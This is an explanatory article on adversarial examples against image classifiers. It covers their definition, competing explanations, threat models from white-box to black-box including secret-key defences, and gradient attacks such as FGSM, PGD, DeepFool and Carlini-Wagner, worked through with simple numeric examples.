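# Adversarial examples at inference time: attacks with full, partial and no knowledge of the model, and defences that change the input or the model

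## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the usual case, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a series of pictures so slightly that the copies were hard to tell from the originals, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified every copy as an ostrich.

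These attacks take place at inference time, after training has ended, and the attacker changes only the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. It lists adversarial examples under "evasion", separately from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the attacker plants a trigger during training, and the model later errs whenever the trigger appears. Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both make a model fail on specially altered inputs. But a backdoor attacker needs access to the training process to create the weakness, whereas an adversarial example exploits one that ordinary training left behind.

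### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. From these numbers, a neural network computes one score, or logit, per class and returns the class with the highest score. A further step converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which researchers treat as probabilities.

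The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's weights using the gradient, a list of slopes that show how much the loss changes for a small change in each weight.

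The same calculus works when the weights are fixed and the input varies. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the gradient with respect to the input has 3,072 entries, one for each value in the picture, and each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. An attacker who can compute this gradient knows which small changes to the picture raise the loss fastest.

### The definition

Write x for the input, y for its correct class, f for the classifier and δ for the change. In the form that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give, x + δ is an adversarial example when

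f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Every value in the altered picture must also stay between 0 and 1. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p indicates the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. A budget is essential because an attacker with no limits could replace the dog with a photograph of a cat. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that a misclassified input always exists somewhere, but it need not be close to the original.

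Most papers use one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The most common limit for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and it lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, which is also just enough to turn a single pixel from black to white. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing both the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

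Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed a wrong label l and searched for the smallest l2 change r such that f(x + r) = l. This gives the distance to the nearest input that the model labels l, whereas the fixed-budget version only determines whether an error exists within the budget. Their attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as success.

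Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count the inputs for which no change within the budget succeeds, but nobody can search every possible change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues stress that the result is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may find changes that the old ones missed. They report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% at 8/255. One of the more robust networks in their comparison reaches 71.07%.

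Attack success rate measures the same outcome from the attacker's side, and it needs a stated criterion for success. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right and an untargeted attack turns 45 of those into errors. Robust accuracy is then 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if it counts only the images the classifier originally got right, and 55% if it counts every image that ends up misclassified. For a targeted attack, the rate may be far lower than either, since most of the errors may be in classes other than the target.

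### Why many tiny changes add up

Classifiers also make mistakes on blurred or grainy pictures, but adversarial changes can cause errors at a much smaller size than random noise does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues drove a small network to 100% error with changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors in the same network, and noise five times that size caused 5% error. Even with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half of them were still classified correctly.

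Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 input values by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "cat" and a negative total meaning "dog". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker's budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Changing one value by the full budget moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise the values with negative weights and lower those with positive ones, so that all 3,072 changes together reduce the score by about 0.96. A cat picture that started with a score of 0.5 would then score about −0.46 and be classified as a dog.

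If the sign of each change is instead chosen by coin flip, the changes are exactly as large as before, but most of them cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.017. The total would have to move nearly 29 standard deviations for this random noise to change the same picture's classification.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, aligned changes of ε to each input move the score by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with n even though no single change exceeds ε. The effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. Aligned changes therefore move the score about 55 times as far as random ones for a CIFAR-10 picture, and about 390 times as far for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks. This implies that training on noisy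 pictures should give little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this, a network that had misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits still misclassified 86.2% after training with random changes of plus or minus ε to every pixel.

### Where the idea came from

Spammers exploited the same arithmetic before anyone applied it to images. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a message. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning filter to find words that would get a message past another. That same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed how such "good words" defeat linear filters. For years afterwards, many researchers hoped that non-linear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade such models, including support vector machines and neural networks.

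Szegedy and colleagues extended the problem to deep image networks in the same year. Their result was more unsettling than the spam cases because these networks classified new photographs very well, and the working assumption was that a tiny change to a correctly classified picture could not change its classification. For every sample they tried, they found a tiny change that made the network misclassify it. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different designs or different training data, so the fault was not specific to one set of weights.

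### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier in the example above, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Designers choose components that respond almost linearly because these are easier to train, and small aligned changes then add up as they do in a plain sum.

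To test this, they built the fast gradient sign method, a standard white-box attack that treats the network as if it were linear and takes a single step. If networks were highly curved, one straight step should often miss. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%, with the deeper network averaging 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. This is good evidence that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time do better than the single step, which Salvatore and colleagues take as a sign that local curvature matters too. The argument also does not explain why training produces weights that let small changes cause errors on so many pictures.

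*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an answer to that last question. It defines a feature as any function of the input, and calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label across the data. A feature is robustly useful if that correlation survives the worst change that the budget allows. The paper argues that many features are useful but not robust, such as faint patterns that correlate with "cat" in the data but that people do not notice and a small change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn these patterns as readily as it learns ears and tails.

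In their main experiment, they took the CIFAR-10 training pictures, chose a random target class for each, altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships and frogs as trucks. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They argue that the network could have learned anything true about the classes only from the adversarial changes.

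A harsher version of the experiment largely rules out the possibility that the network learned from a trace of visible information. Each class has one fixed wrong target, so anything visibly doglike in the training set is consistently paired with the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would do worse than chance on the real test, but the new network scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and obtained 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the harsher one.

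Networks use predictive but fragile patterns, but Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that these account for all adversarial examples. They cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common such cases are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked how far each adversarial change moved the copies' joint output. If the output barely changes, the attack has exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. The share of successful attacks that moved the copies by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes was 64.3% at a budget of 1/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255. By this measure, predictive patterns explain nearly all adversarial examples at the usual budget of 8/255. However, the copies shared one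 architecture and one training recipe, so a weakness that the architecture always produces would be counted as a feature of the data.

Their other finding is more damaging to the claim that vulnerability comes from the data. Ilyas and colleagues had also used a robust network to rebuild the training pictures with mainly robust features, and ordinary training on the rebuilt set gave a fairly robust classifier. They took this to show that vulnerability is a property of the data and not only of the training method. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier kept 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a network trained directly on adversarial examples kept 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had taken a gap of this kind as a sign that robust features alone do not make a robust model. Crawford and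 colleagues think instead that the fragile features had come back, because robust and fragile patterns are entangled, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, and a network can assemble fragile features even from cleaned pictures. On either reading, cleaning the data is not enough, and the claim about the data needs qualifying because what counts as a feature depends partly on the network that processes it.

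Two recent papers link adversarial examples to superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that these features overlap, so small changes to many of them can add up to a large spurious signal in another, much as in the linear example but inside the network. In toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units, more superposition brought more vulnerability, and training for robustness reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. In its toy model, training on adversarial examples discarded exactly the 70 features that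 Elimadi had designated non-robust. This is not very surprising, because he had made those features thirty times weaker than the others.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate in how many independent directions that set extends. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A "cat" region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to any picture, whatever it shows. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, but even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions.

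The correlation is striking, but it may partly result from how the dimension is estimated. Each sample of a region starts as random noise, which the procedure adjusts only until the network's confidence passes the threshold. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples keep most of the noise's spread and the estimated dimension is high. In that case, the estimate partly reflects the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

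None of these accounts is generally accepted, as both Gorton and Lewis and Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. The two older ones conflict less than their papers' titles and slogans suggest, because linearity explains how small changes add up to a large one, and fragile features explain why a trained network's weights point in directions an attacker can exploit.

### Hard cases

People care about wrong answers on inputs whose meaning has not changed. The formal definition is precise, but it uses the norm of the change as a stand-in for whether the meaning has changed. In some cases, a change with a small norm alters the meaning or a change with a large norm preserves it.

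A visible white sticker of 8 × 8 pixels on a black part of a CIFAR-10 picture changes 192 values by the full range, about 32 times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. The picture therefore falls outside a definition based on that budget, and outside any definition that requires the change to be invisible, yet nobody would mistake its subject. Vassilev and colleagues list misread stop signs and people misidentified because of their glasses among the well-known cases of adversarial perturbation, and excluding them would be odd. It is better to keep requiring stated limits but allow other kinds, such as any change at all within a patch of a given size.

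Cropping a tenth off one side of a picture of a dog and stretching the rest back to full size shifts almost every pixel, so the distance in either norm can be very large even though the picture still shows a dog. The limit on the attacker can instead be stated in terms of crops. If an attacker tries many crops within that limit and keeps one that the network gets wrong, the result is an adversarial example. A photographer who made the same crop to improve the composition would produce an identical image, but the network's mistake would be an ordinary error because the photographer wasn't searching for one. The search matters for measurement because a classifier that is right on 99% of random crops may still be wrong on at least one crop of most pictures.

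The norm bound can also allow changes that alter the correct label. The definition keeps the original label y fixed on the assumption, which Szegedy and colleagues state explicitly, that tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. With a larger budget, an attacker may turn a 3 into something that people would read as an 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is right, but the definition counts it as an error. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their MNIST budget of 0.25 by arguing that each pixel is in effect either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. That argument fails at 0.5, because every pixel can then move to the same middle grey. All ten digits can become the same blank square, on which no classifier or person could do better than guess.

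## What the attacker knows: white-box, grey-box and black-box

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a picture. Many attackers don't have them, so a claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless we know what the attacker is assumed to know. This assumption is part of the threat model, which describes the attacker a defence has to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

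An attacker's level of knowledge is usually called white-box (the attacker knows everything), black-box (the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the system) or grey-box (anything between the two). Papers use these terms inconsistently. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained of this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and, instead of redefining the terms again, listed what a defender might reveal or hide. Such a list is the best way to compare the settings.

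### The parts of knowledge

A network's architecture is the set of layers it has and how they connect. An attacker who has the architecture and the weights can run an exact copy of the network and compute its gradients. An attacker who has only the architecture has to train a surrogate model, using the training data or something like it. This is often worth doing because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, images crafted against one network often fool another.

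The defence is anything the designer adds to resist attack, such as a step that compresses each picture before the network classifies it. An attacker may know the network completely but be unaware of this step, or may know that the step exists but not its settings. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker may know how they are drawn but not their values. For example, the attacker may know that a defence shifts each picture sideways by a random distance of up to ten pixels, but not how far it will shift the next one.

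An attacker who can submit inputs to the running system also learns from its outputs. With a score for each class, the attacker can see whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same, rather than only whether the change was enough, which is all a label shows. A model that describes pictures in free text may return neither scores nor labels, in which case the attacker has to decide which descriptions count as wrong.

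### One name, several settings

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines one as knowing every parameter, including those of the defence, but perhaps not the distribution of the training data. This difference seldom matters for crafting adversarial examples, because an attacker can compute the gradient from the weights and the image, without the training data.

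Whether the attacker knows the random draws matters much more. Athalye and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the network, the weights and the defence, but not the draws themselves, only their distribution. Some later work on defences that reconstruct the input gives the attacker the draws as well. The same defence can have very different robust accuracy under these two assumptions. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on clean pictures and applies one of ten transformations, chosen at random, to each picture it receives. For any single transformation the attacker can find a change that fools the classifier, but no change works for more than three of the ten. An attacker who knows the draw in advance always succeeds, so robust accuracy is 0%. An attacker who knows only the list of transformations succeeds at most three times in ten, so robust accuracy is at least 70%. Both figures are "white-box"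 results. If the second attacker may submit the same picture ten times and needs only one error, the chance of success can rise to 97%, so the threat model should also state the number of attempts.

"Grey-box" has no single meaning. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to attackers who know the architecture but not the weights, and to attackers who know both but not the training data. Other common assumptions are that the attacker has data distributed like the training data and knows how the system turns raw inputs into features. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for an attacker who has the architecture and weights but is unaware of the defence, as does *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018).

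Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, use "grey-box" in almost the opposite sense. Their attacker knows how the defence works, has the training data and can see the label for any input, but lacks the defence's secret parameters. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, add a mixed case in which the attacker has most of the weights but not those of the first and last layers. Both papers call an attack grey-box when the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key, whereas *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses "white-box" for attacks by an attacker who never has the key.

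Black-box attackers differ mainly in whether they can query the target model. The table compares the settings, and "Open" marks a point the definition does not specify.

| Setting | Architecture | Weights | Training data | Defence | Random draws or key | Answers from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Vassilev and colleagues | known | known | known | known | open | attacker can compute them |
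| White-box, Athalye and colleagues | known | known | open | known | distribution only | attacker can compute them |
| White-box, some later work on reconstruction | known | known | open | known | draws known | attacker can compute them |
| White-box with a key, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* | known | known | open | known except the key | key hidden | none made with the true key |
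| Grey-box, Vassilev and colleagues, first case | known | hidden | open | open | open | open |
| Grey-box, Vassilev and colleagues, second case | known | known | hidden | open | open | open |
| Grey-box, Guo and colleagues | known | known | open | hidden | hidden | open |
| Grey-box, Taran and colleagues | known | hidden | known | known except the key | key hidden | labels |
| Grey-box, MaungMaung and colleagues | known | partly known | known | known except the key | key hidden | open |
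| Black-box with queries | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | scores or labels |
| Black-box without queries | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | none |

### Why researchers assume a white-box attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to classifiers and say that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box threat model.

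There are practical reasons to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that the code of many detectors is public, and that attackers can often infer the rest or steal it by breaking into a network. If a model's weights are openly published, attackers can download them.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its makers also conceal how it works, because attackers must first work that out. But it argues that, over decades of experience, secrecy has tended to make designs worse indirectly. This could happen with classifiers, since outsiders who might have reported a defence's flaws can't examine it if it is concealed.

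The other argument for the white-box setting is that a defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same budget. An attacker with a full copy of the system can run their own queries on it, so, as Sharad and colleagues observe, access to the real system gives them no extra power. They can also run any black-box attack by ignoring what they know. But a defence that has withstood black-box attackers may still fail if its weights leak.

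This argument is about attackers, but an evaluation can only run particular attacks. A white-box attack that follows a useless gradient may do worse than a simple query attack. Athalye and colleagues treat that result as a sign that the evaluation is flawed.

By these standards, the weakest setting in the table is the one in which the attacker does not know that a defence exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying it and call a defence's success there a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, included such an attacker only to show that some defences failed even then, and they later asked others to stop citing the paper to justify this setting. Guo and colleagues criticise earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle and say that their own should survive an attacker who has information about it, but their grey-box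 attacker has no information about the defence.

Not every study needs a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept that protecting one spam filter, whose model outsiders cannot access, calls for a different evaluation from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. How real attackers behave is a separate empirical question, but if a defence depends on their ignorance, its threat model should include that assumption.

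### Can a secret serve as a key?

Taran and colleagues use Kerckhoffs's principle to criticise the white-box setting. They argue that every secure algorithm relies on a secret, so defences against an attacker who knows everything are unlikely to find much practical use. Their own defence uses a secret key to rearrange the pixels of each picture before the system classifies it. As with a cipher, the attacker knows the method but not the key.

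The objection is fair, and Carlini and colleagues partly accept it. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it, an attacker who queries the system cannot learn anything about it, and it is large enough that nobody can guess it.

The easiest requirement to meet is a large number of possible keys. If the key is an ordering of the n values in an image block, there are n! possible keys (*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, 2020). MaungMaung and colleagues use colour blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, or 147 values, which gives about 10²⁵⁶ orderings.

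A cipher accepts a new key at once, but a classifier trained on pictures shuffled with one key cannot classify pictures shuffled with another. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* therefore replaces the key by retraining the model. Taran and colleagues want a separate key for every device, so that each self-driving car would have its own classifier, and they admit that this makes training more complex. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which proposes keys for a method of detecting adversarial examples, suggests that a vendor could ship different versions to different customers and change the key after an attack.

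Carlini and colleagues give a simple example of a secret that an attacker can recover by querying the model. Suppose the defender adds one fixed random vector to the network's output. An attacker who knows the network can compute its output without the vector, subtract that from the output the defended model returns, and recover the vector after a single query.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* assumes that the attacker never sees an output made with the correct key. Any customer of the deployed service would see such outputs, so a black-box attacker who can query the service has information that this "white-box" attacker lacks. The logical argument for white-box testing therefore does not apply here, because resisting this white-box attacker is no evidence that the defence would resist the black-box one.

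A secret key does not protect a classifier from an attack that works without it, however large, replaceable and well guarded the key is. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works when the attacker has the classifier's weights but cannot compute the secret transformation applied to each picture first. The attacker replaces the transformation with a trainable function and, keeping the classifier fixed, trains the function until the combined model labels the training pictures correctly. The combined model labels new pictures almost as accurately as the defended system. Because the attacker knows every part of it, they can use its gradient to craft adversarial pictures for the real system. Rusu and colleagues used this attack to break an earlier key-based defence that had seemed robust.

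Taran and colleagues foresaw the danger, but their threat model assumes that the attacker cannot train an accurate enough bypass, which a defence of this kind has to demonstrate. The comparison with ciphers is also limited. A good cipher's output is meaningless without the key, whereas a classifier's answers have to be correct, so two accurate classifiers with different keys will agree on most pictures. An attacker may therefore need only a nearly correct copy of the classifier, even though a nearly correct decryption key would be worthless. Carlini and Wagner similarly defeated all ten of the methods they studied for detecting adversarial examples, even without the detectors' exact parameters.

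Defenders still rely on the idea. In Rusu and colleagues' defence, LINAC, only a 64-bit seed is secret. LINAC hindered the bypass attack, although that attack did better than the others they tried, and they do not claim that the defended classifier is robust. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker knows everything except one fixed string of secret bits, and treats that string as random, with a probability for each possible value. This is more demanding than assuming that the attacker gives up, but it still leaves open what the system's answers would reveal about the string.

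### A private fine-tune, a hidden step and a secret seed

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the result private. The attacker can't see the final weights but can download the original model, which is similar to the target. Calling this setting black-box would leave that out, so it is more useful to say that the attacker knows the architecture and the starting weights but not the final weights.

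MaungMaung and colleagues tested a version of this case with a secret key. They started with a public image model that had 80.15% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrained only its first and last layers on pictures shuffled with the key. The resulting private model had 71.98% accuracy on clean pictures. Attacks with an l-infinity budget of under 2% of the pixel range reduced the public model's accuracy to 0%. The same kind of attack, crafted on the public model, left the private model's accuracy at 64.74%. When the attacker instead fine-tuned a copy with a guessed key and used it to craft the attack, the private model's accuracy was 70.65%.

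The last figure is not reassuring, because an attacker who knows about the defence can still use the public model to reduce accuracy to 64.74% or lower. The reported attacks also use only the attacker's own copies, although the paper describes a service that answers users' queries. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't shuffle the pixels and may leave the private model much closer to the public one. An attacker can also succeed with a guessed key. The same paper reports that accuracy under an earlier key-based defence fell from 66.95% to 10.06% when the attacker trained a copy with one.

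Keeping a preprocessing step secret usually gives little protection. If a service secretly compresses pictures as JPEG files, the attacker has perhaps 100 quality settings to consider and can look for a change that survives most of them. Guo and colleagues tested a step that might be more useful to keep secret, which rebuilds each picture from small patches taken from a database of a million. The defender could hide this database. Athalye and colleagues, who broke this defence with full knowledge of it, note that it may be stronger against an attacker who does not know the exact process. However, the patches came from the ImageNet training set, from which an attacker could draw a million of their own. Hiding the database would help only if attacks built on one such database failed on another.

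How well a secret random seed works as a key depends on how often it changes. Sharad and colleagues generate a new seed for every picture and use it to add noise to each pixel. If the seed is long and unpredictable, an attacker learns nothing about the next draw from earlier answers. With a 16-bit seed, an attacker could try all 65,536 possible patterns of noise. But even a perfect seed hides only the draw, and attackers who knew the distribution defeated the defence by searching for changes that worked across many draws. More randomness made them work harder or use larger changes.

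If the seed is fixed, as in LINAC, the defended classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. An attacker with query access can therefore keep testing changes to the picture until one succeeds, without learning the seed.

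## White-box attacks: following the gradient

White-box attacks use the gradient of the loss to search for an adversarial example. They differ in the kind of example they search for and in how they update the input. These differences matter to defenders because the reliability of a robust accuracy figure depends on the attacks used to measure it.

### Two forms of the problem

The attacker can fix a budget and look for the most damaging change within it:

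maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss for the correct label y. Alternatively, the attacker can insist on a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces one:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The fixed-budget form uses the loss instead of the predicted label because a tiny change to a picture almost never changes the label, so the label gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The minimum-change form is harder to solve, but once an attacker knows the smallest successful change for every picture, the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right and that need a change larger than ε.

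To see how the attacks work, suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂. It answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier answers "cat". The slopes of this score are 2 and −3 everywhere, whereas a network's slopes change from one input to the next.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

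The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues makes a single change:

δ = ε · sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the aligned change from the earlier linear example, with the slopes of the loss in place of the weights. Every value moves by the full ε, so only the sign of a slope matters, not its size.

In the example, raising the loss means lowering the cat score, so x₁ should fall and x₂ should rise. A step of 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.3), which has a score of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the classifier outputs "dog". The score falls by 2 + 3 = 5 times the size of the step, so the smallest l-infinity change that reaches the boundary, where the score is zero, is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08.

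For an l2 budget, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. The score then falls by ε times √13, the Euclidean length of (2, −3). An l2 budget of 0.1 lowers the score only to about 0.04, so the attack fails, although a budget of 0.1 was enough in l-infinity.

The method is exact when the classifier is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network the method is approximate, because the slopes at x may be different a short distance away.

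### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack of this kind. Its l-infinity version repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. For an l2 budget, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if the change is longer than that.

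With a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.03, PGD lowers the cat's score from 0.4 to 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05 in its first three steps. The fourth step would land outside the budget, at (0.38, 0.32), so the projection moves it back to (0.4, 0.3). The fast gradient sign method reached the same point in one step, so the extra steps gain nothing on a linear score. On a network, the best direction may have changed by the second step, and PGD can follow it.

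PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. An attacker can also run it several times from different points, called restarts, and count the attack on a picture as successful if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial examples, using the common budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart, but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack based only on the gradient of the loss would reach a much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

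### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, solve the minimum-change form by treating the classifier as linear, moving to the point where the linear version would change its answer, and repeating. For a linear score s(x) with weights w, the shortest l2 route to the boundary is

r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

In the example, ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 9 = 13, so r is −0.4/13 times (2, −3), or about (−0.062, 0.092). Its l2 length is 0.4 / √13, or about 0.11. The smallest l-infinity change, (−0.08, 0.08), is slightly longer in l2, but r is larger in l-infinity because its second entry exceeds 0.08. Adding r puts the point exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it, which gives a score of −0.008.

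On a network, the first jump usually misses the boundary, so DeepFool recomputes the slopes at the new point and jumps again until the label changes. With more than two classes, it divides each rival class's gap in score by the length of the gap's gradient and jumps towards the class with the smallest result, which may not be the one with the second-highest score. If a "fox" score trailed "cat" by 0.6 but the gap closed at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, the fox boundary would be only 0.06 away, closer than the dog boundary at 0.11.

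For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool found changes that averaged 0.19% of the picture's length, measured as a vector of pixel values. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of pictures. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per picture, ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

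### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed how far from the smallest change DeepFool can end up. Their attack replaces the hard requirement of a wrong label with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Z stands for the logits, and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The difference inside g is the highest other logit minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, the penalty falls to zero once the two are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by κ, which produces a more confident error.

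The constant c sets the weight of the penalty for not yet having reached the target. In the example, the score is the margin of "cat" over "dog". With c = 0.05, the best trade-off between the size of the change and the penalty is (−0.05, 0.075), which leaves a score of 0.075, so the model still predicts "cat". At c ≈ 0.062, the best change reaches the boundary and is the same as DeepFool's. With κ = 0.2, the score has to fall to −0.2, and the required l2 change grows from 0.11 to 0.17.

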